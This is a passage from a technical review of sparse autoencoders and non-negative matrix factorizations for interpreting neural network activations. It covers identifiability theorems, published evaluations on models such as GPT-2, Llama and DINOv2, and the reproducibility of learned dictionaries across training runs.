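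Weights can be hard to compute even when they are unique. Shi and colleagues compare a single linear readout with a method that solves an optimization problem for each sample. To recover $m$ active components, the number of dimensions the linear readout needs grows almost as fast as $m^2$, while the optimization needs only about $m \log(K/m)$ dimensions. An SAE's encoder is much closer to the linear readout, since it applies one matrix and then sets some results to zero.

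### Crossing planes instead of corners

Sparsity can also identify the profiles without any anchor samples. Suppose every sample contains exactly two components and any four profiles are linearly independent. Samples that contain dogs and grass lie in one plane through the origin, and samples that contain dogs and snow lie in another. These two planes meet along a line, which is the profile for dogs. Planes with no component in common, such as the plane for dogs and grass and the plane for cats and snow, meet only at the origin. So a researcher who can find the planes can find the profiles from the lines where the planes meet.

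*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves a general version. If the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the samples contain enough different combinations of $m$ components, the true factorization is the only one with $K$ components and at most $m$ active per sample, up to order and scale. As with separability, the factorization is unique only among those that meet the same condition, which here is sparsity. The theorem allows weights and profiles of any sign, and more components than dimensions.

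The theorem asks for a huge number of samples:

$$n = m\binom{K}{m}^2$$

For 1,000 components with two active at a time, that is about 500 billion samples. For 4,096 components with 40 active, it is more than $10^{194}$. These numbers of samples are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough.

Training may also fail to find the answer even when it is unique. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in 80 dimensions from 100 random profiles, with five active in each sample. Such profiles almost certainly meet the spark condition, but those learned by a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. On the same data, the average was 0.81 for an SAE that learned the most frequent components first.

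### Components that rarely meet

Newer theorems deal with SAEs specifically and use conditions that are less strict than an exact fit. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, replace the requirement that a component appears alone with a requirement that it keeps changing its company. They assume an exact factorization with non-negative weights, scale each sample's weights to length 1, and add four conditions:

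- **Sparsity.** No sample has more than a fixed number of active components, however large $K$ is.
- **Strength.** When a component is active, its average weight is not close to zero.
- **Low co-occurrence.** Among the samples that contain one component, the share that also contains any particular other one is far below $1/\sqrt K$.
- **Incoherence.** All profiles are nearly perpendicular to each other.

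Averaging all the samples that contain dogs should reinforce the profile for dogs. The other components in those samples point in many different directions, so each should contribute little to the average.

The theorem shows that the profiles are almost unique, with an error that shrinks as $K$ grows. Unlike the earlier theorems, it also covers alternative factorizations with a different number of components. An alternative may split a component into several, such as a dog component into large dogs and small dogs, but some non-negative combination of the pieces must point in almost exactly the same direction as the original profile.

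Chen and colleagues tested the co-occurrence limit on artificial data with 256 components in 48 dimensions, where $1/\sqrt K$ is about 6%. Recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. They also trained SAEs on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody knows its true components, so they measured reconstruction, sparsity and consistency instead of recovery.

Published SAEs suggest that the condition fails in practice. With 16,384 components, the limit is 0.8%, but the dense entries in Gemma 2 2B would accompany every other component more than 10% of the time even if they were independent of the others. Hierarchies exceed the limit by more, since a component for animals is active whenever a component for dogs is. If the dense entries correspond to real components, the theorem doesn't apply to the full set.

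### Dictionary entries that don't cancel

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask the more modest question of whether two SAEs trained on the same activations would give the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, but agreement wouldn't prove that the answer is true.

They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well from the same dictionary while activating different entries. In the compass example, one encoder could explain (0, 0, 2) with east and west, and another with north and south.

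Their main condition rules out such cases. Take two random samples and let $S$ be the set of all entries that are active in either one. For any weights $v$ on those entries, positive or negative, the condition requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|v\|^2 \ \le\ \|vH\|^2 \ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\|v\|^2$$

where every profile has length 1. So no combination of these entries may come close to cancelling. If one sample contains east and west and another contains north and south, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) give exactly zero, and the condition fails for any $\delta$ below 1. Checking only the sets that occur in the data makes this much easier to satisfy than the standard version, which covers every possible set.

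The theorem also requires varied weights and varied combinations of entries. For every entry, some pairs of samples must share that entry and no other, as in the example of the crossing planes. If both SAEs meet these conditions, the differences between their dictionaries and between their weights go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues measured the cancellation condition on Pythia-160M and on the vision network DINOv2, using SAEs with 4,096 entries, of which 40 were active. The deviation from the condition is zero when all the entries are perpendicular. On Pythia it was 0.183 for a standard SAE and 0.114 for one trained with a penalty on cancellation. These figures are averages over about 80 directions, while the theorem concerns the worst one. A direction that cancels completely counts as 1, so several directions could cancel completely and the average could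 still be 0.114.

The reconstruction error on Pythia is also a problem. It was between 0.15 and 0.18 with activations scaled to length 1, and the theorem guarantees little unless the error is close to zero. But superposition alone doesn't prevent an SAE from learning a stable dictionary. On artificial data with 4,096 components in 768 dimensions, an SAE with a more powerful encoder reached an error of 0.001 and learned almost the same dictionary every time.

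### What the best dictionary looks like

Dorrell studies which dictionaries could minimize the usual training objective, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. Dorrell makes no assumptions about how the network produced the data but does assume an ideal encoder, so the results describe the objective rather than any particular SAE.

For two entries $a$ and $b$ whose weights sometimes reach zero, one necessary condition is simple. Divide the weight of $b$ by its average over all samples, and look only at samples in which $a$ is inactive. The range of values there must include

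$$1 - \cos\theta_{ab}$$

where $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the two profiles. If the profiles are perpendicular, $b$ must therefore sometimes reach its average weight or more while $a$ is inactive.

Now let $a$ be "dog" and $b$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so the only value in the range is zero, and the condition holds only if the two profiles are identical. The best dictionary can't contain both entries unchanged. It might instead have one entry for labradors and another for all other dogs. When SAEs split concepts this way, the cause may be the training objective rather than the network.

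Separable data can satisfy Dorrell's conditions, but separability doesn't guarantee that a component will be recovered when the dictionary has extra entries. Suppose two components have the perpendicular profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sample contains one unit of each. The penalty on its weights is 2. A new unit-length entry in the direction of the mixture would need a weight of only 1.41. With enough entries, the objective is lowest when every distinct direction in the data has its own entry. This is the trivial factorization, where the samples themselves are the profiles and every sample therefore looks pure.

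Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using the 3,700 entries that were sufficiently active, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. Dorrell found no violations on text like the training data, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia, computer code, and activations from other layers. This is good evidence that the SAE suits its training data. It doesn't show that the entries are the network's own components, because a dictionary with separate entries for labradors and other dogs would also satisfy the condition.

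### What a low training loss can hide

A perfect reconstruction can be meaningless, as it is when a factorization has one component per neuron. If nothing limits the number of active entries, an SAE can reconstruct signed activations perfectly in the same meaningless way, using two entries per neuron, one for each sign.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the problem is general. They approximate the reconstruction error for components so rare that, on average, at most one is active per sample. If an SAE has more entries than there are true components, many different solutions bring this approximation to zero, and some of these recover none of the components. They propose fixing some entries at known directions, which requires researchers to know some of the components in advance.

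Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work out the best possible solution for a simple SAE. In one example, three components share two dimensions.

| Component | Profile | True weight | Weight from the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | (0, −1) | 0.8 | 0 |

The activation is (0.5, 0.2), because B and C mostly cancel. The SAE has all three profiles right and reconstructs the activation exactly, but its weights make A look like the strongest component when it is the weakest. A better encoder could not fix this, because the activation shows only the difference between B and C.

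Opposite profiles also complicate evaluation. Researchers often count a component as recovered if a dictionary entry lies along the same line, even if it points in the opposite direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how opposite pairs, combined with an encoder that passes only positive values, can produce entries that match a direction but have no causal effect.

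Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the true components if they are so sparse that almost every non-zero sample contains only one, and if no two profiles have a positive inner product. The first condition is a much stronger version of the anchor-sample requirement, because nearly every non-zero sample has to be an anchor. Real activations are far from meeting it if the SAE counts of 38 or more active entries per token are even roughly right.

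The second condition is just as restrictive. At most $2d$ directions can have no positive inner products with each other, which rules out 4,096 components in 768 dimensions. If the profiles also satisfy the half-space condition, the limit falls to $d$, because the profiles must be linearly independent. Suppose they were dependent. Moving the negative terms to the other side would give two equal non-negative combinations of different profiles. Their shared squared length would be a sum of products that are all zero or negative, so both combinations would be zero. But the half-space condition prevents a non-negative combination with a positive weight from being zero. So this guarantee can't cover superposition in data whose cone has a tip.

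These are results about particular models and objectives, and Shi and colleagues caution that they don't mean every trained dictionary has these faults.

### Looking for fewer components

A researcher can also avoid superposition by looking for fewer components. A layer may represent tens of thousands of components over all possible texts, but only those active in a particular data set matter for factoring it. For example, Shafran and colleagues looked for at most 400 components in layers with thousands of neurons. With so few components, the profiles can be linearly independent, in which case the determinant criterion and the formula for the weights work again.

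In the compass example, suppose we choose texts in which south never occurs. East, north and west are linearly independent, so (0, 0, 2) can now only be east plus west.

Independence is still not enough, because a good fit does not determine $Q$. The analyst also needs either anchor samples or both sufficiently scattered weights and a rule such as minimum volume.

The result also depends on whether the excluded components are really absent. If south does occur, a sample with north and south still measures (0, 0, 2). The three-component model fits this exactly as east plus west, so the residual is zero even though the components are wrong. For a sample of pure south, the closest non-negative fit is half east and half west, which is off by a full unit in the second channel. Large residuals can therefore reveal a missing component, but a component may be missing even when the residuals are small.

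Even a small data set can involve many components. At 38 active entries per token, ten unrelated tokens could involve 380 different entries. To limit the number of components, the texts also have to be similar enough to use the same ones repeatedly. Even then, some other components will probably be active and end up in the residual.

Omitted components can also distort the profiles the analyst keeps. Dorrell shows that under the dictionary-learning objective, a dictionary with an entry for dogs but none for labradors must absorb part of the labrador direction into the dog entry, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Ordinary least squares has the same effect. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "labrador" adds (0, 1), and one of four dogs is a labrador. The best single profile for the four samples is then proportional to (1, 0.3), which matches neither component.

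Narrow data also make it hard to identify components that don't vary independently. If every sentence is in English, the component for English is present in every sample, and a factorization may spread it over all the other profiles. If every dog is in a park, and the weights for dogs and parks always rise and fall together, the two become one component. More varied text would separate them, but it would also add components, and the total could again exceed the number of dimensions.

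## What have non-negative factorizations found in networks?

Researchers have used NMF and semi-NMF to find object parts in image networks and concepts in language models. People can usually make sense of the components, and amplifying one often changes a model's output in the expected way. But the researchers judged components by how interpretable and useful they were, and didn't test whether different components would have fit the same activations equally well.

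### Object parts in image networks

Collins and colleagues believed they were the first to apply NMF to the activations of a trained network. They took small sets of related pictures, treated each position in a picture as a sample, and plotted each component's weights as a heat map. When they used one component for pictures of a gymnast, it covered most of her body. Using two components separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth gave a component that covered the beam.

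Collins and colleagues scored components by their overlap with hand-labelled parts, which is the area both cover divided by the area either covers. For cow heads the overlap was 45%, against 42% for a method trained on labelled parts. For horse heads it was only 31%, against 47%. Using one component, they also drew a correct box around the main object in 43.5% of pictures in a standard test, slightly above the previous best of 42.0%. But with one component there is no mixing and $Q$ is just a number, so this result can't show whether larger factorizations are unique. They repeated their factorizations from different random starts, but reported only how much the overlap scores varied.

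Image patches are better candidates for anchor samples than tokens. A patch may show only an elephant's leg, much as a pixel in a satellite picture may show only water. However, a patch's activation in a deep layer also depends on the surrounding picture, so even this patch's activation may not be pure.

According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a 2021 comparison of k-means, principal component analysis and NMF on ReLU networks found that NMF gave the most interpretable concepts, probably because positive and negative entries cancel in principal component analysis, which makes individual components hard to read. This result favors NMF for readability, but the most readable components are not necessarily the ones the network uses.

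Thomas McGrath and colleagues also applied NMF to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They displayed each component's weights on the chessboard, and some components seemed to mark threats or possible moves. They judged the components by eye, and relied mainly on supervised tests to show which chess concepts the network had learned.

### Components that help people predict a network

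In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested whether NMF components help people understand an image classifier. They collected pictures that the network assigned to one class, cut them into random crops, and factored the crops' activations. To measure a component's importance, they randomly scaled its weights and recorded how much the network's output changed. In one example, the network mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The two most influential components seemed to represent dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow.

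Participants studied the network's decisions with or without explanations, then predicted its decisions on new pictures. The table gives their average accuracy over three sessions. ACE is an earlier method that clusters activations instead of factoring them.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| NMF components | 85% | 85% | 53% |
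| NMF components with heat maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The components helped considerably on the first two tasks but not on the third, where no explanation method clearly helped. In another test, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different component. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other people 61%, while guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

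These are good results for an explanation method, but they don't depend on uniqueness. A component that mixed wolves with snow could also help someone predict when the network will answer "wolf". Fel and colleagues note that the factorization is generally not unique, and their algorithm guarantees only a locally best fit.

### Semi-NMF on language models

Signed activations rule out plain NMF for most language models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2021 study that applied a method close to semi-NMF to BERT, an early transformer. The most detailed study is the one by Shafran and colleagues, who factored MLP activations from 200 sentences. In the notation used here, their algorithm works as follows:

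1. Fill $W$ with random non-negative numbers and $H$ with random numbers of either sign.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the profiles by least squares, with a small constant $\lambda$ for numerical stability:
$$H \leftarrow (W^{\top}W + \lambda I)^{-1}W^{\top}Y$$
3. Hold the profiles fixed and multiply every weight by a non-negative number:
$$W \leftarrow W \odot \sqrt{\frac{[YH^{\top}]_+ + W[HH^{\top}]_-}{[YH^{\top}]_- + W[HH^{\top}]_+}}$$
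Here $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix $M$, and $[M]_-$ keeps the sizes of its negative entries. The multiplier is above 1 when a larger weight would improve the fit and below 1 when a smaller one would.
4. In each profile, keep the largest 1% of entries, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2 Small, keep 5%.
5. Rescale the components and repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

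Plain semi-NMF is never unique, but the 1% limit in step 4 rules out many of the alternative solutions, because widening the cone would usually give each profile non-zero entries at most of the neurons that any of them uses. The limit could help to identify the network's true profiles if they are that sparse, but otherwise it forces the algorithm to return different ones.

The scores can't show which is the case. Shafran and colleagues also tried limits of 5% and 10% on Llama 3.1 8B, often with similar results. Steering generally worked somewhat better at 1%, but concept detection was best at 1% in some layers and at 10% in others.

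### How well the components detect and steer

To test detection, Shafran and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to describe each component from the tokens where its weight was largest. The model then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. For each sentence, the researchers computed the cosine between the component's profile and the activation at every token, and kept the highest value. The detection score is

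$$\log \frac{\text{average for matching sentences}}{\text{average for unrelated sentences}}$$

A positive score means the profile matches the intended sentences better. More than 75% of the components had positive scores. Overall, the components did about as well as large public SAEs or better, and they beat SAEs with 100 entries that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the researchers found it difficult to train an SAE on so little data.

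The steering test prompts the model with "I think that" and amplifies one component while the model continues the text. The researchers tried seven strengths and both signs, and generated eight continuations for each combination. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, both from 0 to 2. A component's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting, so it is high only if both ratings are high.

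Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. But the scores were low. In Llama, the average score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best layer tested, out of a possible 2.

Two features of the steering test limit what it can show about the factorization. Semi-NMF gives each profile a definite sign, because the weights can't be negative, but the test uses whichever sign works better. In later layers, the researchers based each description on the words that the component makes more or less likely, rather than on the texts that activate it. A good score there shows that the component can produce text about those words, but not that it is active when the model reads about them.

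### Shared neurons and hierarchies

Shafran and colleagues also factored the profiles repeatedly, using fewer components at each step, to see how the profiles combine. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences about time, components for individual days merged into components for parts of the week and then for days in general.

The profiles for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for the names of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised Monday's score by 2.0 and lowered the scores of all the other days. The separation wasn't perfect, since Saturday's neurons also raised Sunday's score by 0.7. These results are good evidence that the groups have different effects. But a neuron that belongs to only one of the seven profiles is not necessarily an anchor neuron,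 because components outside the comparison may use it too.

A broader test used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members. On average, a parent component in Llama promoted 46% of the words that its child components promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen components. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the network, not an artifact of the method. The random comparison can't fully establish this, because the algorithm fits parent profiles so that combinations of them reproduce the child profiles. We would therefore expect parents and children to promote some of the same words even if the hierarchy were an artifact.

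### Do different starts give the same components?

An appendix compares random starting values with two more systematic choices, one based on k-means clusters and one on singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. The table shows average detection scores in four layers of Llama and the average number of iterations the algorithm took to converge.

| Start | Layer 0 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 31 | Rounds |
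|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.99 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 0.48 | 3,325 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2.76 | 0.94 | 2.26 | 0.47 | 2,474 |
| k-means | 2.55 | 0.79 | 2.45 | 0.85 | 1,484 |

The differences in score are small compared with the variation between components, and the steering scores are similar too. Shafran and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of starting point, which is fair as a statement about performance. But they compare only scores, not components, so the appendix provides no evidence for or against uniqueness. One run could return separate components for cats and dogs, and another could return two different mixtures of them, with similar average scores.

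### From directions to regions

The group's next method gives up the search for a single set of additive parts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the residual stream into regions and describe an activation $y$ in region $k$ as

$$y = \mu_k + z A_k + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the 10 rows of $A_k$ are directions of variation within the region, and $z$ gives the position along them. They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", and others a broad topic, such as film genres.

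This model has its own version of the $Q$ problem, since rotating the 10 directions within a region changes them without changing the fit. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole 10-dimensional space as the meaningful object. This is sensible, because it limits their claims to what the data can determine.

In steering tests, the region centres beat SAE entries and difference-in-means in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma, although prompting the model to discuss the concept worked even better. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve steering scores, so we can't use those scores to determine how many regions there are. The main experiments don't include semi-NMF, so they don't show whether it would also work at this scale.

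In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Shafran and Mor Geva worked on both the survey and the original study, so the caution doesn't come from rivals. The original study used at most 500 components, and using thousands would take further engineering, according to the paper.

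The survey also lists uniqueness guarantees as a strength of NMF, citing separability. But those guarantees don't apply to the semi-NMF results. The algorithm doesn't search for anchor samples, and Shafran and colleagues didn't check whether their components have any.

### What a good score leaves open

A random mixture of unrelated components would probably fail both the detection and steering tests, so good scores are evidence against many alternatives.

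These tests check whether a component fits its own description, which researchers have a language model write after they find the component. The tests therefore don't penalize coherent mixtures. If a factorization merged cats and dogs, the language model could describe the component as "pets" and write sentences about pets, which the component would detect well. Amplifying the component would probably produce text about pets too.

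Two useful decompositions can fit the same data, as the weekday results show. Suppose one neuron responds to any day, a second only to Monday and a third only to Tuesday. Texts about Monday then produce the activations (1, 1, 0), and texts about Tuesday produce (1, 0, 1).

| Decomposition | Profiles | Sample about Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | one unit of Monday |
| A shared part and two specific parts | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | one unit of "day" and one of "only Monday" |

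Both decompositions are exact and non-negative. The first is unique among those with two components, because each day has both an anchor sample and an anchor neuron, but that doesn't rule out the second, which has three. If the neurons behave like the groups in GPT-2 Large, every component in either decomposition would steer the model sensibly, so steering couldn't show whether the network represents "day" as a separate part.

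### Has anyone looked for the corners?

No published study appears to have run successive projection, GeomNMF or a minimum-volume method directly on network activations. The factorizations above minimize reconstruction error and do not search for samples that contain only one component.

A related study, *Shape of Elephant* (2021), searched for the corners of two collections of word embeddings, GloVe and fastText, which assign each word a fixed vector. It took the words at both ends of each principal axis as candidate corners and merged candidates with similar neighbouring words. For each corner, it then picked two others at random and checked how many words fell outside the triangle they formed. Most words fell inside, and the words nearest to each corner usually had a clear theme. But this check used two-dimensional projections, and a point inside the triangle in a projection can still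 be a corner in the full space.

Levinson's search for simplices in Gemma comes closer. It uses a neural version of archetypal analysis, which describes each sample as a weighted average of a few extreme points. Levinson first tried the procedure on a small transformer trained on five hidden Markov models at once. It found all five simplices, each with the right number of corners, without using the true belief states. The average $R^2$ was 0.61. This is the best evidence so far that an unsupervised search can find corners in a network, although supervised maps fit much better.

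It still doesn't test the separability theorems. The corners belong to groups of SAE entries, so the result depends on the SAE. The fitted map is also nonlinear, while the theorems assume $Y = WH$. An anchor-finding algorithm would be simpler to try on ReLU image networks. Their activations always satisfy the half-space condition, a few components can describe a small set of pictures, and researchers could check by eye whether each selected patch shows a single part.

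## Does anchoring components to the data make them reproducible?

An Archetypal SAE is a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries must be weighted averages of activations, or close to such averages. Ordinary SAEs learn partly different dictionaries on each training run, and this constraint was meant to make them reproducible. Archetypal SAEs scored very well on reproducibility, but a later study traced the improvement to a starting point that all the runs shared. Separability also ties profiles to samples, so this result might count against it too.

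### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160m. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, making the average cosine between partners as high as possible. They did this once for the profiles and once for the encoder vectors, which determine when an entry is active. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

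Only 42% of the entries were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs increased the share of entries with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the country-name entry.

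Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on the residual stream of Pythia-160m, using 500 million tokens, and averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs. For TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest weights at each token, the average over three runs was about 0.80. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to. If 70% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of the entries would have no close match. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

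Common entries were much more reproducible than rare ones. The average cosine was 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active entries and 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

On artificial data, agreement between runs can be higher or lower than agreement with the true profiles. When Song and colleagues used 160 entries for 80 true components, the best-matching entries had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true profiles, but the runs scored 0.77 with each other. Several entries could represent the same component, and different runs learned different entries. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 100 known profiles, standard SAEs scored 0.57 with each other but 0.48 with the true profiles.

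### Which entries change

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the 10% share, but it levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

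The unstable entries mattered less for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. They also tended to respond to surface details, such as punctuation or fragments of words. Individual entries changed from run to run, but together they occupied similar subspaces. This may be because the SAE finds the right subspace but its training doesn't favor any particular set of directions within it.

The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 profiles general directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. Entries for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. Searching for corners wouldn't solve this problem. A cone in a plane has at most two corner lines, so at least 18 of the 20 profiles can't be corners.

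Reproducibility also depends on the type of SAE, but the evidence conflicts on which type is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less reproducible than SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. The GPT-2 results support the first finding: 76% to 81% of entries were highly stable with the penalty, compared with 50% to 62% with TopK. However, the SAEs trained with the penalty explained less of the variance at a similar number of active entries.

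### Dictionary entries built from samples

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more reproducible by restricting where the entries can go. Thomas Fel also led the CRAFT study of image classifiers. In the notation used here, their dictionary is

$$H = BC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are fixed reference points. Each row of $B$ is non-negative and sums to one, so the rows of $BC$ are weighted averages of the reference points and lie in their convex hull. The term $\Lambda$ lets each entry differ from its value in $BC$ by at most $\delta$, which is zero in the strict version and small but positive in the relaxed version.

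Using every activation as a reference point would require an impractically large $B$, since the main data set had over 250 million tokens. The method therefore works as follows:

1. Group the activations with k-means and put the cluster centres in $C$. The main experiments used 32,000 centres.
2. Start with $B$ as the identity and $\Lambda$ at zero, so that each entry begins as one of the cluster centres.
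3. Train the encoder, $B$ and $\Lambda$ to reconstruct the activations. At each step, set negative entries of $B$ to zero, rescale its rows to sum to one, and shorten any row of $\Lambda$ that is longer than $\delta$.

The researchers also prove a bound on the distance between two strict archetypal dictionaries, but it doesn't show that repeated runs will agree. For two runs on the same data, the bound is $2\sqrt{K}\,\|Y\|_F$, where $\|Y\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the data. Any two dictionaries inside the data's convex hull satisfy this bound, however different they are, so the evidence for stability comes only from the experiments.

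### What the first experiments found

The main comparison used the vision network DINOv2 and dictionaries with 2,000 entries. Agreement is the average cosine after one-to-one pairing.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on the weights | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
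| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |

Convex NMF is an older method whose profiles must also be weighted averages of samples. The archetypal SAE seemed to be as reproducible as the older factorizations and as accurate as a modern SAE.

But semi-NMF was just as reproducible without keeping its profiles in the hull, so agreement doesn't require that constraint. Plain semi-NMF never has a unique solution. The version compared here added a sparsity penalty, which may favour some solutions over others. However, an algorithm can also return the same answer every time just because of how it searches.

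Fel and colleagues then tested whether the methods could separate known objects. They made twelve sets of images. Each set had 9 to 20 kinds of object, such as different gems, and each image contained four objects. They gave each dictionary one entry per kind. For each kind, they found the single entry and threshold that best predicted whether an object of that kind was present. On DINOv2 activations, the average accuracy was 94.8% for the strict archetypal SAE, 83.0% for semi-NMF, 81.4% for the TopK SAE and 76.5% for convex NMF.

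The lower scores are worse than they look because always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time with 20 kinds of object and 56% of the time with nine. Convex NMF may therefore have done little better than this guess. Since it also builds its profiles from samples, that constraint alone probably doesn't explain the archetypal SAE's success.

In another test, archetypal entries more closely matched the directions that image classifiers use for their classes. With the largest dictionary for ResNet-50, the average best match was 0.62, against 0.31 for a TopK SAE. The use of cluster centres could partly explain this, because images of the same class may well form clusters.

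### How much the shared start explains

Brzozowski and Chung noticed that the archetypal runs all began with the same dictionary, because they shared cluster centres and $B$ always started as the identity. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison began with different random dictionaries. The agreement between archetypal runs after training could therefore be left over from their shared start. The researchers call agreement at the end of training "stability" and reserve "stabilization" for runs that start with different dictionaries and become more similar during training.

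Two experiments retrained the SAEs with different combinations of constraint and starting point. One used the original public code on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and the other used the residual stream at layer 6 of Pythia-160m. The activations were centred first because a shared mean direction can make unrelated entries look similar. In the table, distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between paired entries, so lower is better.

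| SAE and starting point | Vision: distance | Vision: variance explained | Pythia-160m: distance | Pythia-160m: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal with the constraint off, cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| Ordinary, cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

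When both started from the cluster centres, an ordinary SAE was more reproducible than the archetypal SAE, whose constraint made its runs diverge more. The constraint also reduced the variance explained on Pythia by about 16 percentage points. The last two rows are identical because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE with that start, so they count as one result.

This shows that a shared start can produce agreement without the constraint. To test whether the constraint helps when the starts differ, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random $B$ and $\Lambda$. They trained on 50 million tokens and measured the average distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The archetypal runs moved closer together, from about 0.88 apart to about 0.35, but more slowly than ordinary SAEs with random starts, which ended about 0.17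 apart.

These two figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which come from one-to-one pairing, a different text source and a different length of training. The set-up clearly matters, since archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at almost zero distance throughout the 50 million tokens but ended 0.170 apart in the table.

### How far the ablation goes

The vision experiment covers one class of images, and the language experiment covers one layer of one small model. Brzozowski and Chung didn't search for better training settings, and they note that longer training could change how the methods rank. Their random-start experiment used 4,096 cluster centres for 4,096 entries, whereas the original vision comparison had 32,000 centres for 2,000 entries. The archetypal SAE might fit better with more centres per entry.

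The random start may also have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If each random row of $B$ spread its weight over thousands of centres, the averages would be close to zero after centring, and the random $\Lambda$ would largely determine each entry's direction. The starting distance of 0.88 is about what unrelated random directions in 768 dimensions would give. A fairer test would start each run from a different set of cluster centres, so that the starts differ but remain tied to the data.

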